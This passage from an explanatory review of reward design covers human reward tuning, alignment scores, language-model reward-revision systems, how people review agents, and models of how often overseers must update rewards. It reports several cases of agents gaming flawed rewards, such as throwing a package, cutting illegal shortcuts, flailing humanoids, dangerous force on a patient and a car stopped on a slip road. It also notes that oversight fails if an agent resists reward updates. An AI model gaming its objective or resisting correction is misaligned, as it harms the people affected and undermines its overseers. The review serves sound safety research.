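This ignores discounting and the end of the episode, and assumes that an agent that keeps drinking is never thirsty. If it were thirsty on one step in ten, staying would return about 4.8, still twice as much as the trip.

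When the food is three steps from the water, however, about 73 per cent of crossings succeed, and a successful one returns 6.55 over 16 steps, compared with 4.8 for staying. A designer who happened to draw that layout might see a well-fed agent and consider the reward function finished.

The obvious fix, changing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0, is not enough. A lucky trip to the far corner then returns −0.35, because the penalties on the walk back slightly outweigh the reward from the meal, while staying at the water returns 0. One participant, P5, noticed this during the study and said the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too high, since the agent would incur it on the way back to the water. With that penalty also set to 0, the trip returns 8.65 and staying still returns 0.

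Understanding the problem did not always lead to a working reward. P23 explained that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. P23's own reward function still gave 0.5 for that condition, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about professional practice because they come from one toy task, and participants had an hour and little at stake. A team designing a reward for a robot has longer to think and colleagues to consult, but it also has more weights to set, cannot calculate the best policy, and often has no agreed task metric. Professionals probably make the same mistake, because the crash-prone driving rewards that Knox and colleagues found also have terms that look sensible individually but add up to a bad reward.

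### Scoring a reward against human rankings

P25 could have found the fault before training any agent, by comparing the return from staying at the water with the return from a trip to the food. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is the record of one run.) A person who knows the task ranks a set of runs from best to worst, or picks the better run in each of several pairs. The designer then calculates each run's return under a draft reward and counts how often the reward and the person agree:

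score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A fourth option is a gamble, with a 90 per cent chance of the safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of the crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would rather stay parked. Four options make six pairs, and the person and the reward agree on five of them:

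score = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67

Ties lower the score. If a crash returned 0, the same as staying parked, the reward would rank four pairs in the same order as the person, one in the opposite order and one as a tie. The score would then be 3 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

The first version's one disagreement is about whether to accept a crash in one trip out of ten, which is more serious than a score of 0.67 suggests. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so designers should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

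A designer can calculate the score without a "true" reward to compare against or a training run, so they can recalculate it immediately after changing a weight. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Adding terms that provably preserve the best policy doesn't change it either, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same conditions.

People don't have to rank many runs, at least in Hungry Thirsty. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on small sets of runs and compared the results with scores based on 1,200 runs. The correlation was 0.83 with 12 runs and 0.93 with 25. They chose the 12 runs to cover poor, middling and good behaviour. With a set of only good runs, people might not notice that a reward function favours disastrous behaviour.

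The researchers also tested whether the score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent of the time with it. Their reported workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. But the researchers used the same task metric to produce the "expert" ranking and to decide which reward was better, so participants could have done well by simply choosing the larger score. The time savings also don't account for the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

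### Tuning a lunar lander with and without the score

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which practitioners set the reward weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight terms, covering changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of them to learn what the expert wanted, and then tuned the weights.

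Eleven practitioners took part. After every change to the weights, all of them saw the return of each run in each pair, so they could check whether the run the expert had preferred had the higher return. Six also saw the alignment score. Nobody trained an agent during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad over 125 attempts.

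Agents from the group with the score landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent for the other group. Participants with the score also reported about 30 per cent less workload. The individual results make the comparison look less solid:

| Group | Alignment score of final reward | Share of landings on the pad | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
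| Without score | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| Without score | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |
| Without score | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Without score | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| With score | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| With score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| With score | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| With score | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| With score | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| With score | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |

The average for the group without the score came entirely from one of its five members. If one more had succeeded, it would have doubled to about 40 per cent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.042, one-sided test for improvement). The group with the score also rated its experience in reward design slightly higher, which may have contributed to the difference, and 11 people are too few to rule this out. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with more people.

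A good score did not guarantee a good agent. Rewards that scored 0.61 and 0.68 produced no landings on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 produced only landings on the pad. The participant who reached 0.73 had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward ranked the clips well, but it was sparse, and the agents trained on it reached the pad only 17 per cent of the time. The coefficient measures whether a reward describes the task, but a designer still has to train an agent to find out whether it can learn from that reward.

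Low scores did coincide with failure, and some of the causes were simple. The distance term measures the change in distance to the pad, so it needs a negative weight to reward the lander for approaching. One participant in each group gave it a positive weight, which rewarded the lander for moving away. Their reward functions scored 0.41 and 0.42, and none of the resulting agents reached the pad.

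Tuning still took many revisions with the score. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it, and individual totals ranged from 5 to 89.

### Fitting the weights automatically

If a designer makes 44 changes to raise a score, a computer can reasonably take over the search. Most optimisation methods improve weights in small steps, though, and a count of agreeing pairs doesn't move until a pair flips from disagreement to agreement. The second half of the 2026 paper therefore introduces a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

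Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh( α × (G₁ − G₂) )

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs in a pair. The label y is 1 if the person preferred run 1 and −1 if they preferred run 2. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A pair contributes almost 1 when the preferred run has a much higher return than the other, and almost −1 when it has a much lower one. The computer adjusts the weights to raise the average contribution. The same method can train a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements and serves as the reward.

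Cross-entropy, the usual alternative, changes the weights most in response to the pairs that the reward gets most wrong. This helps if the labels are right, but if a person clicked on the wrong clip, or judged by something that no term measures, it moves the weights in the wrong direction. Soft-TAC is almost flat for badly wrong pairs, so they have little influence. However, this also means it does little to correct a reward that starts out badly wrong about a correct label.

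In Lunar Lander, rewards fitted to the same 148 comparisons led to landings on the pad 70 per cent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that chance could explain. The Soft-TAC result is close to what participants with the score achieved by hand. The simulator's standard reward led to landings on the pad 100 per cent of the time, so the fitted rewards did not capture everything that matters.

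The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers fitted one weight, for progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons that favoured the faster lap. Soft-TAC set the weight at 7.0, which gave an average lap time of 271 seconds. Cross-entropy set it at 0.5, which gave 278 seconds, and the game's standard reward gave 276. Results were weaker in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where a neural network learned the reward from people's ratings without any hand-written terms. Agents averaged about 1,000 points with either method, compared with about 2,500 when they trained on the true reward.

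### Working rules for revision

Of the habits below, only the alignment score has been tested directly in these studies. The rest are based on the mistakes participants made, and most take little effort.

Booth and colleagues advise defining two reward functions, a fixed one that states the task and an adjustable one that helps the agent learn. In Hungry Thirsty, the fixed one would be [0, 0, 1, 1]. The designer can then report the agent's return under each and notice when it rises under the adjustable reward but not under the fixed one.

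Before each training run, the designer should work out the returns of a few imagined runs, including one that does nothing and one that repeats the easiest rewarded action until time runs out. For P25, this would have taken five lines of arithmetic. If someone who knows the task can also rank a dozen varied runs, the designer can calculate the alignment score after every change.

Designers should set some layouts aside before tuning begins, including the most extreme ones they expect, and use them only to test finished candidates. A layout that has prompted a revision no longer counts as held out, so a long project needs new ones. The experts in the study would have caught many of the faults in their reward functions by testing one layout with food and water in opposite corners. For larger environments, Booth and colleagues point to a method by He and Dragan that searches for situations where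 a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. Booth and colleagues also see their findings as support for inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant.

Designers should retrain with each of the last few candidate rewards, not only the favourite, using a different algorithm, a different learning rate and several random starting points. Each run should last as long as the final one will. How much this matters depends on the use. A company that uses one algorithm can accept a reward that suits it, provided that it tests the reward again whenever it changes the algorithm. Researchers who compare algorithms need to tune the reward for each one with the same effort and compare the results by the task metric.

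Finally, designers should keep a log of every version. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* recommends "reward reports" for any real-world system. For a project in progress, a useful entry records the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions, step length, algorithm and its settings, and the task metric in each layout. It should also state what the designer saw that prompted the change and what they expected it to do. Only half of the 30 experts ever named a specific fault before changing their reward. With a log, P20 could have retrained the agent with both the abandoned reward and the final one, and found that the abandoned one was more than a hundred times better with DDQN.

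## Letting a language model revise the reward

Such a log records the task, the reward code and the results of each version, which is most of what a language model needs to take over the revisions. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes the reward as a short program, agents train on it, and the model rewrites the program using the results. These systems can try far more rewards than a person can. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each, while most of the systems below train agents on 20 to 112 rewards per run. Someone or something still has to judge the agents, and the systems differ mainly in how much of that work they leave to people.

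### One round, step by step

Most later systems follow the pattern that Ma, Liang and colleagues set in *Eureka* (2023). Their system gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that names the quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It withholds any reward function that came with the simulator. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run of Eureka, on a task in which a simulated robot arm must press a button:

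1. Write: the model produced eight reward functions in Python.
2. Check: a quick test confirmed that all eight ran without errors.
3. Train: a standard algorithm trained a separate agent on each reward for a million steps.
4. Score: the best agent pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts, and the worst never did.
5. Select: the system kept the best reward and dropped the other seven.
6. Revise: the model received a record of how each term of the winning reward (named "reach", "press" and "center") had changed during training, and used it to write an improved version.

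All eight rewards came from the same model and instructions. A designer who had asked for only one might have got the 0 per cent version and concluded that the method doesn't work. Asking for several also protects against programming errors. If half of all drafts failed to run, the chance of all 16 drafts failing would be one in 65,536.

The record of each reward term's value during training helps the model find what to change. If a term's value stays constant, for example, the agent is probably learning nothing from it. When Ma, Liang and colleagues gave the model only the task score, the average result relative to human-written rewards fell by 28.6 per cent.

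They also show several revisions of a reward for a robot hand that must turn an object. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand scored higher by keeping away from the object. Two of the people who tuned the lunar lander made the same kind of sign error. A revision replaced the distance with a term that is close to 1 when a fingertip is at the object and shrinks towards 0 as the fingertip moves away. Other revisions made the rotation term stricter, added a penalty for spinning the object too fast and set weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

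Eureka ran five rounds of 16 candidate rewards. On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83 per cent), its final rewards did at least as well as those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Its first drafts were worse on average than the human rewards, but later rounds surpassed them. Two rounds of 16 also beat a single round of 32, so revising the rewards helped even when the number of candidates stayed the same. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same task metric used in the final comparison. The result is good evidence for a wide search guided by a trusted metric, but much weaker evidence for tasks without one.

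### When the task metric leaves something out

Nobody judges behaviour during Eureka's main loop. People write the task metric beforehand, and the search can't correct anything they forgot. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, which counted as a success under the metric because the package reached the target.

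The RDA system uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it. After each round, it examines recordings of every agent, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and gives a reason for each score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the reasons to revise it. With the revised reward, the humanoid pushed the package as instructed.

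On four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents succeeded about as often as Eureka's and followed the instructions more closely. However, Lee and colleagues measured instruction-following by having another vision-language model rate five videos of each agent. If both models tend to miss the same faults, the ratings would not reflect those faults.

### Adding human judgement

A person can guide the revision by writing comments. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the user watches a recording of the trained agent and sees its learning curve, but not the code. The user types what is wrong, and the model rewrites the reward. These comments can clarify an ambiguous instruction. When the researchers asked for a reward that would make a four-legged robot lie down, they didn't say which way up. After seeing the result, the user wrote that the torso should be "top down,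 not bottom up", and the next agent lay down correctly.

Comments also helped with a harder task, in which a robot arm had to place one cube on top of another and let go. When the model had an expert's reward for a related task as an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Without the example, the first drafts were worse and comments improved them less. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works for people who don't know reinforcement learning.

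In a side experiment with a running humanoid, Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced the automatic record with everyday comments about how the humanoid should run. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of the resulting agent with videos of Eureka's best automatic agent. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, which ran more steadily but more slowly, and so would have ranked lower on the task metric, forward speed.

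A person can also compare two behaviours instead of describing what is wrong with one. In the system that Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues present in *REvolve* (2024), ten evaluators in each round watch 20 pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one. The system turns their choices into Elo ratings, the method that ranks chess players. Every agent starts at 1500, and the formula predicts how often agent A should beat agent B:

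expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The winner of a comparison gains 32 × (1 − its expected score) points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the two agents have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. If one is rated 1600 and the other 1400, the higher-rated agent gains about 8 points for a win, and the lower-rated agent gains about 24.

REvolve uses the ratings to choose which rewards to keep. It keeps a varied population rather than only the best one, and the model creates new rewards by changing one term of a kept reward or combining the best terms of two. Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and the model receives their answers as text.

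To test the finished agents, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators. They compared REvolve and Eureka, each with human feedback and with automatic feedback, and added an expert's hand-written reward:

| Task | REvolve, human | REvolve, automatic | Eureka, human | Eureka, automatic | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 | 1397 |
| Humanoid running | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 | 1407 |
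| Robot hand opening a door | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 | 1415 |

Human feedback gave a moderate advantage in all six cases. The Elo gaps imply that an agent trained with human feedback would win about 57 to 67 per cent of comparisons with its automatic counterpart. The researchers repeated each search only twice, and the human versions received both preferences and comments, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The ten evaluators made 200 comparisons in every round, or 1,400 over the full seven rounds.

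Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, reduced this work to one comment per round. Their system designs rewards for a racing game from the instruction to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, a language model writes ten rewards, and the system trains agents on five of them. A vision-language model compares every pair of agents and picks an overall winner. A researcher watches only the winner and comments on it. The search ends after four rounds.

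The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players. Experts had refined its reward over a long period. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time colliding with other cars or off the course than the worst of five Sophy agents. The off-course limit was necessary because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. All ten searches with human comments ended in a valid agent. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten did. A version with human comments but only one reward per round produced eight valid agents.

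The person's comments therefore seem to have mattered more for acceptable driving than the number of rewards in each round. Three of the ten full searches produced an agent that beat Sophy, compared with one of ten for each alternative. That difference could be due to chance. During the search, the system judged agents after a fifth of the final training time, which risks reward overfitting, but the final agents still performed well.

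The vision-language model was a reasonable substitute for human judges in choosing the winner. It agreed with them on 74 per cent of pairs, while they agreed with each other on 79 per cent. The model's agreement with the judges fell to 63 per cent when it had only video, as they did, and to 71 per cent when it had only the recorded driving data, such as positions and speeds.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

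Each of these systems did well in its inventors' tests, but those tests used different tasks, language models and training methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework and compared six of them on 21 tasks. Five of the six trained 40 agents per search. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and trailed RDA on the fourth. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

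This comparison doesn't show how much human judgement helps. The researchers ran REvolve in its automatic form, which uses a numerical score instead of people's preferences, and the six methods did not include Text2Reward or the Gran Turismo system.

They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, across nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved copy of the agent that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last copy
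- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Most of the others had no clear effect, including many of the researchers' own inventions. With 30 tests at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, chance would make about one useless choice look helpful, so a team should retest the four on its own task. The researchers then added a few simple choices to RDA, trying 24 combinations on four tasks. Two versions of the result ranked first and second, both across all 21 tasks and across only those not used in development. "Simple" describes the search procedure, and the rewards it produces may still be elaborate.

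Later rounds brought smaller gains than early ones. REvolve's original experiments also showed little improvement after the fifth round. The benchmark's researchers think this happens because most rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly adjusts the weights. The Gran Turismo work supports this explanation. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues refitted the weights of their generated rewards to match their best one, the match was almost perfect, so the rewards had differed mostly in their weights. Once revisions stop introducing new terms, an automatic method for fitting weights is probably a more efficient way to continue.

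Further rounds of revision help most when the first drafts fail. With a fixed budget of 16 rewards per search, the researchers compared a single round of 16 with several smaller rounds on ten robot-arm tasks. The number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three, which first drafts did not reliably solve, the single round did worst.

Attempts to save training time by rejecting bad rewards in advance have had little success. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues filtered draft rewards with the alignment coefficient, calculated from the vision-language model's earlier choices. The filter needed about 100 choices to predict results well above chance, but each search collected at most 40. The benchmark's researchers instead checked whether each reward scored a recorded expert higher than an agent acting at random. All of the roughly 600 drafts passed, so the check saved no training.

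A designer also can't judge a revised reward by how closely it resembles an expert's. On the robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward supplied with the task. Among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. The distance was almost unrelated to how well the agents performed. Ma, Liang and colleagues similarly found that some of Eureka's rewards correlated negatively with the human-written ones and trained much better agents.

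### What two human raters saw

If a reward can look nothing like an expert's and still score well, people need to check the behaviour itself. The two researchers who rated the benchmark's agents scored not only completion but also, for most tasks, naturalness (whether the agent did the task in the way they expected). They did not know which method had produced each clip. This table gives the full results for completion, with ratings and benchmark scores both on a scale from 0 to 1:

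| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care tasks (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The correlation is low for both the care tasks and the humanoid tasks, but for different reasons. In the care tasks, people's ratings were higher than the benchmark scores, probably because the video misled them. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place.

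People rated the humanoids much lower than the benchmark did. The reference reward gives a humanoid credit for keeping the right posture while moving forward, and many agents did this by flailing in ways that neither rater would call walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 trained policies exceeded 75 per cent of the reference reward's success level, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable reward, so the fault was in the reference reward, and people could see it by watching the video.

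Both the video and the main score could mislead a designer about the scratching agent that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. The agent did well on the reference reward but poorly on a second reward that Assistax provides to represent patients' preferences. A designer who tracked both rewards would have had a reason to investigate.

The study has only 257 clips and 300 ratings, and both raters helped write the paper. They both rated only 24 clips for completion, with a correlation of 0.83 between their ratings, and only 17 for naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the care tasks runs from 0.00 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be close to the one for robot-arm tasks. The evidence from the humanoids is firmer, because anyone watching the backwards-hopping controller can see that it isn't walking.

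A vision-language model rated the same clips. For low-scoring agents, its ratings were about as accurate as the human ones. For high-scoring agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least reliable guidance once the agents are good and the remaining differences are small.

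### What a reviewer needs besides video

In the benchmark's searches, the vision-language judge saw 20 still frames from each run. A care task lasts 1,000 steps, which leaves about 50 steps between frames, so a brief blow to the patient could fall entirely between two of them. A person who watches the whole clip would at least see the movement. But force is not the only thing that video can hide, so reviewers need several measurements alongside the clip, chosen for the ways the task can go wrong:

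| Possible fault | Why video can hide it | What to show with the clip |
|---|---|---|
| The robot presses too hard | Force is mostly invisible | Highest contact force, next to the safe limit |
| The tool stops short of its target | The camera is too far away or at a bad angle | Distance to the target and time in contact |
| The robot moves at the wrong speed | Speed is hard to judge, especially with an odd gait | Average and highest speed |
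| A car cuts a corner or nudges a rival | The moment is short and the race is long | Total time off the course and in collisions |

The highest value of a measurement matters as much as its average, because a scratching agent could apply gentle pressure for 999 steps and a dangerous force for one, and the average would still look harmless. An automatic judge should receive the same measurements, since driving data raised the vision-language model's agreement with people from 63 to 74 per cent in Gran Turismo.

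Reviewers also need to know what the judge and the language model received. Besides the badly placed cameras, the benchmark's researchers found inaccurate task descriptions, which more training would not have fixed. Reviewing only the clips that a rater was unsure about isn't enough either. In the human study, low-confidence ratings were no less accurate than medium-confidence ones, although the sample is too small to be sure.

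Showing people only the winner of each round, as the Gran Turismo system does, saves time but hides mistakes by the vision-language model that judges the agents. If the model discards a careful driver in favour of a reckless one, the reviewer sees only the reckless one and blames the reward. Adding one randomly chosen loser to each review would give the reviewer a chance to notice the model's mistake. It also helps to keep at least one measurement, such as peak force, out of both the reward and the selection of winners. The search then won't favour agents that merely look good on that measurement, so the measurement remains a useful check.

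## Deciding how often people should review

A reviewer with good clips and the right measurements can still look too late. An agent may improve outcomes for a while and then make them worse under the same reward, so reviews have to be frequent enough to catch the decline. How frequent depends on how quickly the agent changes things and on what the reward leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models both mathematically.

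### A reward that covers part of what people value

In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person can't specify everything they value, so the reward covers only some of the attributes. The agent then changes the world bit by bit to raise that reward as far as possible.

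Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The total value to its designer is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

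Suppose that the four attributes start at 1, 2, 6 and 7, and that none can fall below 0. (These starting values are invented.) The squares add up to 90, which leaves a little room for improvement at no cost. This is one path the agent could take:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
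| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Reward at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises in every row, but the total peaks at 20, the highest possible value, and ends lower than it started. Rewarding revenue and engagement made sense at first because the system was short of both, but the agent increased them until rewarding them no longer made sense.

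This is a lucky path. An agent that first took resources only from diversity would peak at about 19.4 but end in the same place. If the agent's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete reward eventually brings the total below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because each further gain in revenue is worth less compared with what the agent gives up for it. Second, some attribute outside the reward must be able to fall far enough. In the example, a floor of 0 is low enough to leave the designer worse off than at the start, but it also stops the loss at 14.1.

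The result holds for every route the agent could take, so a better training algorithm doesn't help. The first condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete reward that an agent can optimise forever while the total keeps returning to an acceptable level.

### When regular updates guarantee improvement

In the second version of the model, the person looks at the world at regular intervals. Each time, they can keep the reward, replace it or switch the agent off. To choose well, they need to know what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's sensitivity:

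sensitivity = extra value per unit of the attribute / extra resources per unit of the attribute

In the recommender, each unit of any attribute adds 1 to the total. Because the limit applies to squares, a small increase in an attribute with value s uses resources at a rate of 2s. Its sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for revenue at the start and about 0.07 for well-being. A small amount of resources adds seven times as much value if it goes to revenue rather than well-being. With these numbers, the attributes with the lowest values are always the most sensitive.

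Each update then guarantees an improvement if three things are true:

- The reward covers the attributes that are currently most sensitive, and trades them off against each other as the person would.
- The agent wastes nothing. It lowers diversity, for example, only if revenue or engagement gets the resources.
- The world stays close to its state at the last review.

The last condition sets the review interval:

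agent's top speed × review interval ≤ safe distance

If the safe distance is 2 units and the agent can move the world by half a unit a day, people must review at least every four days. If an upgrade doubles the agent's speed, they must review at least every two days.

The safe distance also changes over time. In the proof, the guaranteed gain grows in proportion to the distance moved and to the gap in sensitivity between the attributes inside and outside the reward, while the possible loss grows with the square of the distance. As the world approaches a good balance and the worst shortages disappear, the gap narrows and the safe distance shrinks, so people need to review more often or the agent needs to move more slowly.

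### Which attributes each review should select

The next table applies the rule to the recommender, with a reward that can cover two attributes at a time. The agent's moves between reviews are invented, but none are wasted and they stay within the limit.

| Review | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value | Reward until the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 16 | Revenue and engagement |
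| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 18 | Revenue and engagement |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 7 | 19.2 | Engagement and diversity |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6 | 19.8 | Engagement and diversity |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | None: switch the agent off |

The third review came slightly late. If revenue and engagement rose at the same rate, the total had already peaked at about 19.3 and started to fall, because the agent was still taking resources from diversity after it had become scarce. The reviewer corrected this by adding diversity to the reward and dropping revenue.

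Reaching a total of 20 also took luck. Another round is no longer guaranteed to help once the three lowest attributes are equal, because a reward that can include only two attributes must leave out one that matters just as much. For example, when revenue, engagement and diversity are at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, the total is only 19.2, but an agent working on any two of the first three might take resources from the other one.

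Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that reviews lead to the best possible total if the agent also leaves every attribute outside the reward unchanged. At each review, people then select the most and the least sensitive attribute. In the example, the first reward covers revenue and well-being, which meet at about 5.5, and the second covers engagement and diversity, which meet at about 4.5. Two more rounds, each pairing one of the higher attributes with one of the lower, bring all four to 5. But building an agent that affects nothing outside its reward is itself a hard problem.

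### What happens when an assumption fails

If the agent can waste resources, the guarantee no longer holds. Its reward would go up even if it raised revenue by a hundredth of a unit while destroying a hundred units of well-being. If nothing limits its speed, a destructive enough agent will do this damage before any review, however early. The best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, which the person gets by switching the agent off immediately. In the recommender, where nothing can fall below 0, the worst agent would leave a total of just over 3. A speed limit would cap the loss in each interval but wouldn't guarantee a gain.

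A person who reviews regularly can also do harm by choosing the wrong attributes to reward. If they rewarded diversity and well-being throughout, the agent would drive revenue and engagement to 0, and the total would again end at 14.1.

Avoiding this mistake is harder in practice than in the model, where the reviewer sees the true value of every attribute, including the one the designer left out because nobody could measure it well. But a reviewer needs less information than a full reward function would. A user survey every few months could show that well-being had become the scarcest attribute, even though its results would be useless as a reward for each recommendation.

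The guarantee also requires that the person can still change the reward, so it fails if the agent resists updates. The model leaves out the cost of reviews, so more frequent reviews are always better under it. It shows what a review interval must achieve, but a team has to make its own estimates of the safe distance, the agent's speed and the cost of people's time.

### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

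Reviews at regular intervals work best if behaviour changes gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether it does in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents of different sizes on each reward, and scored the agents on a separate task metric. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

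| Environment | Flawed rewards | Larger agents did worse on the task metric | The change was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward measures the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merge, which slows the motorway traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stop the car on the slip road. The average speed rises because the motorway has far more cars than the slip road, but the average journey gets longer because the stopped car never arrives.

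Anyone who had reviewed only the small agents would have approved the reward, however often they checked, because those agents did nothing wrong and their results showed no trend toward a stopped car. Each agent came from its own training run, so the jump happened between one network size and the next, not during training. This is a reason to review the reward whenever a team moves to a larger network.

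Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, its reward stayed about the same and the task metric fell. Giving the pandemic agent better information through more infection testing lowered the task metric slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the task metric and then lowered it. A new sensor or a faster control loop is also a reason to review.

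Whether some of these outcomes are harmful depends on what one counts as the goal. The larger pandemic agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored badly because the task metric included the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. The larger insulin agents reduced patients' risk but cost more. Some people would prefer the larger agents in both cases, though the stopped car is harder to defend.

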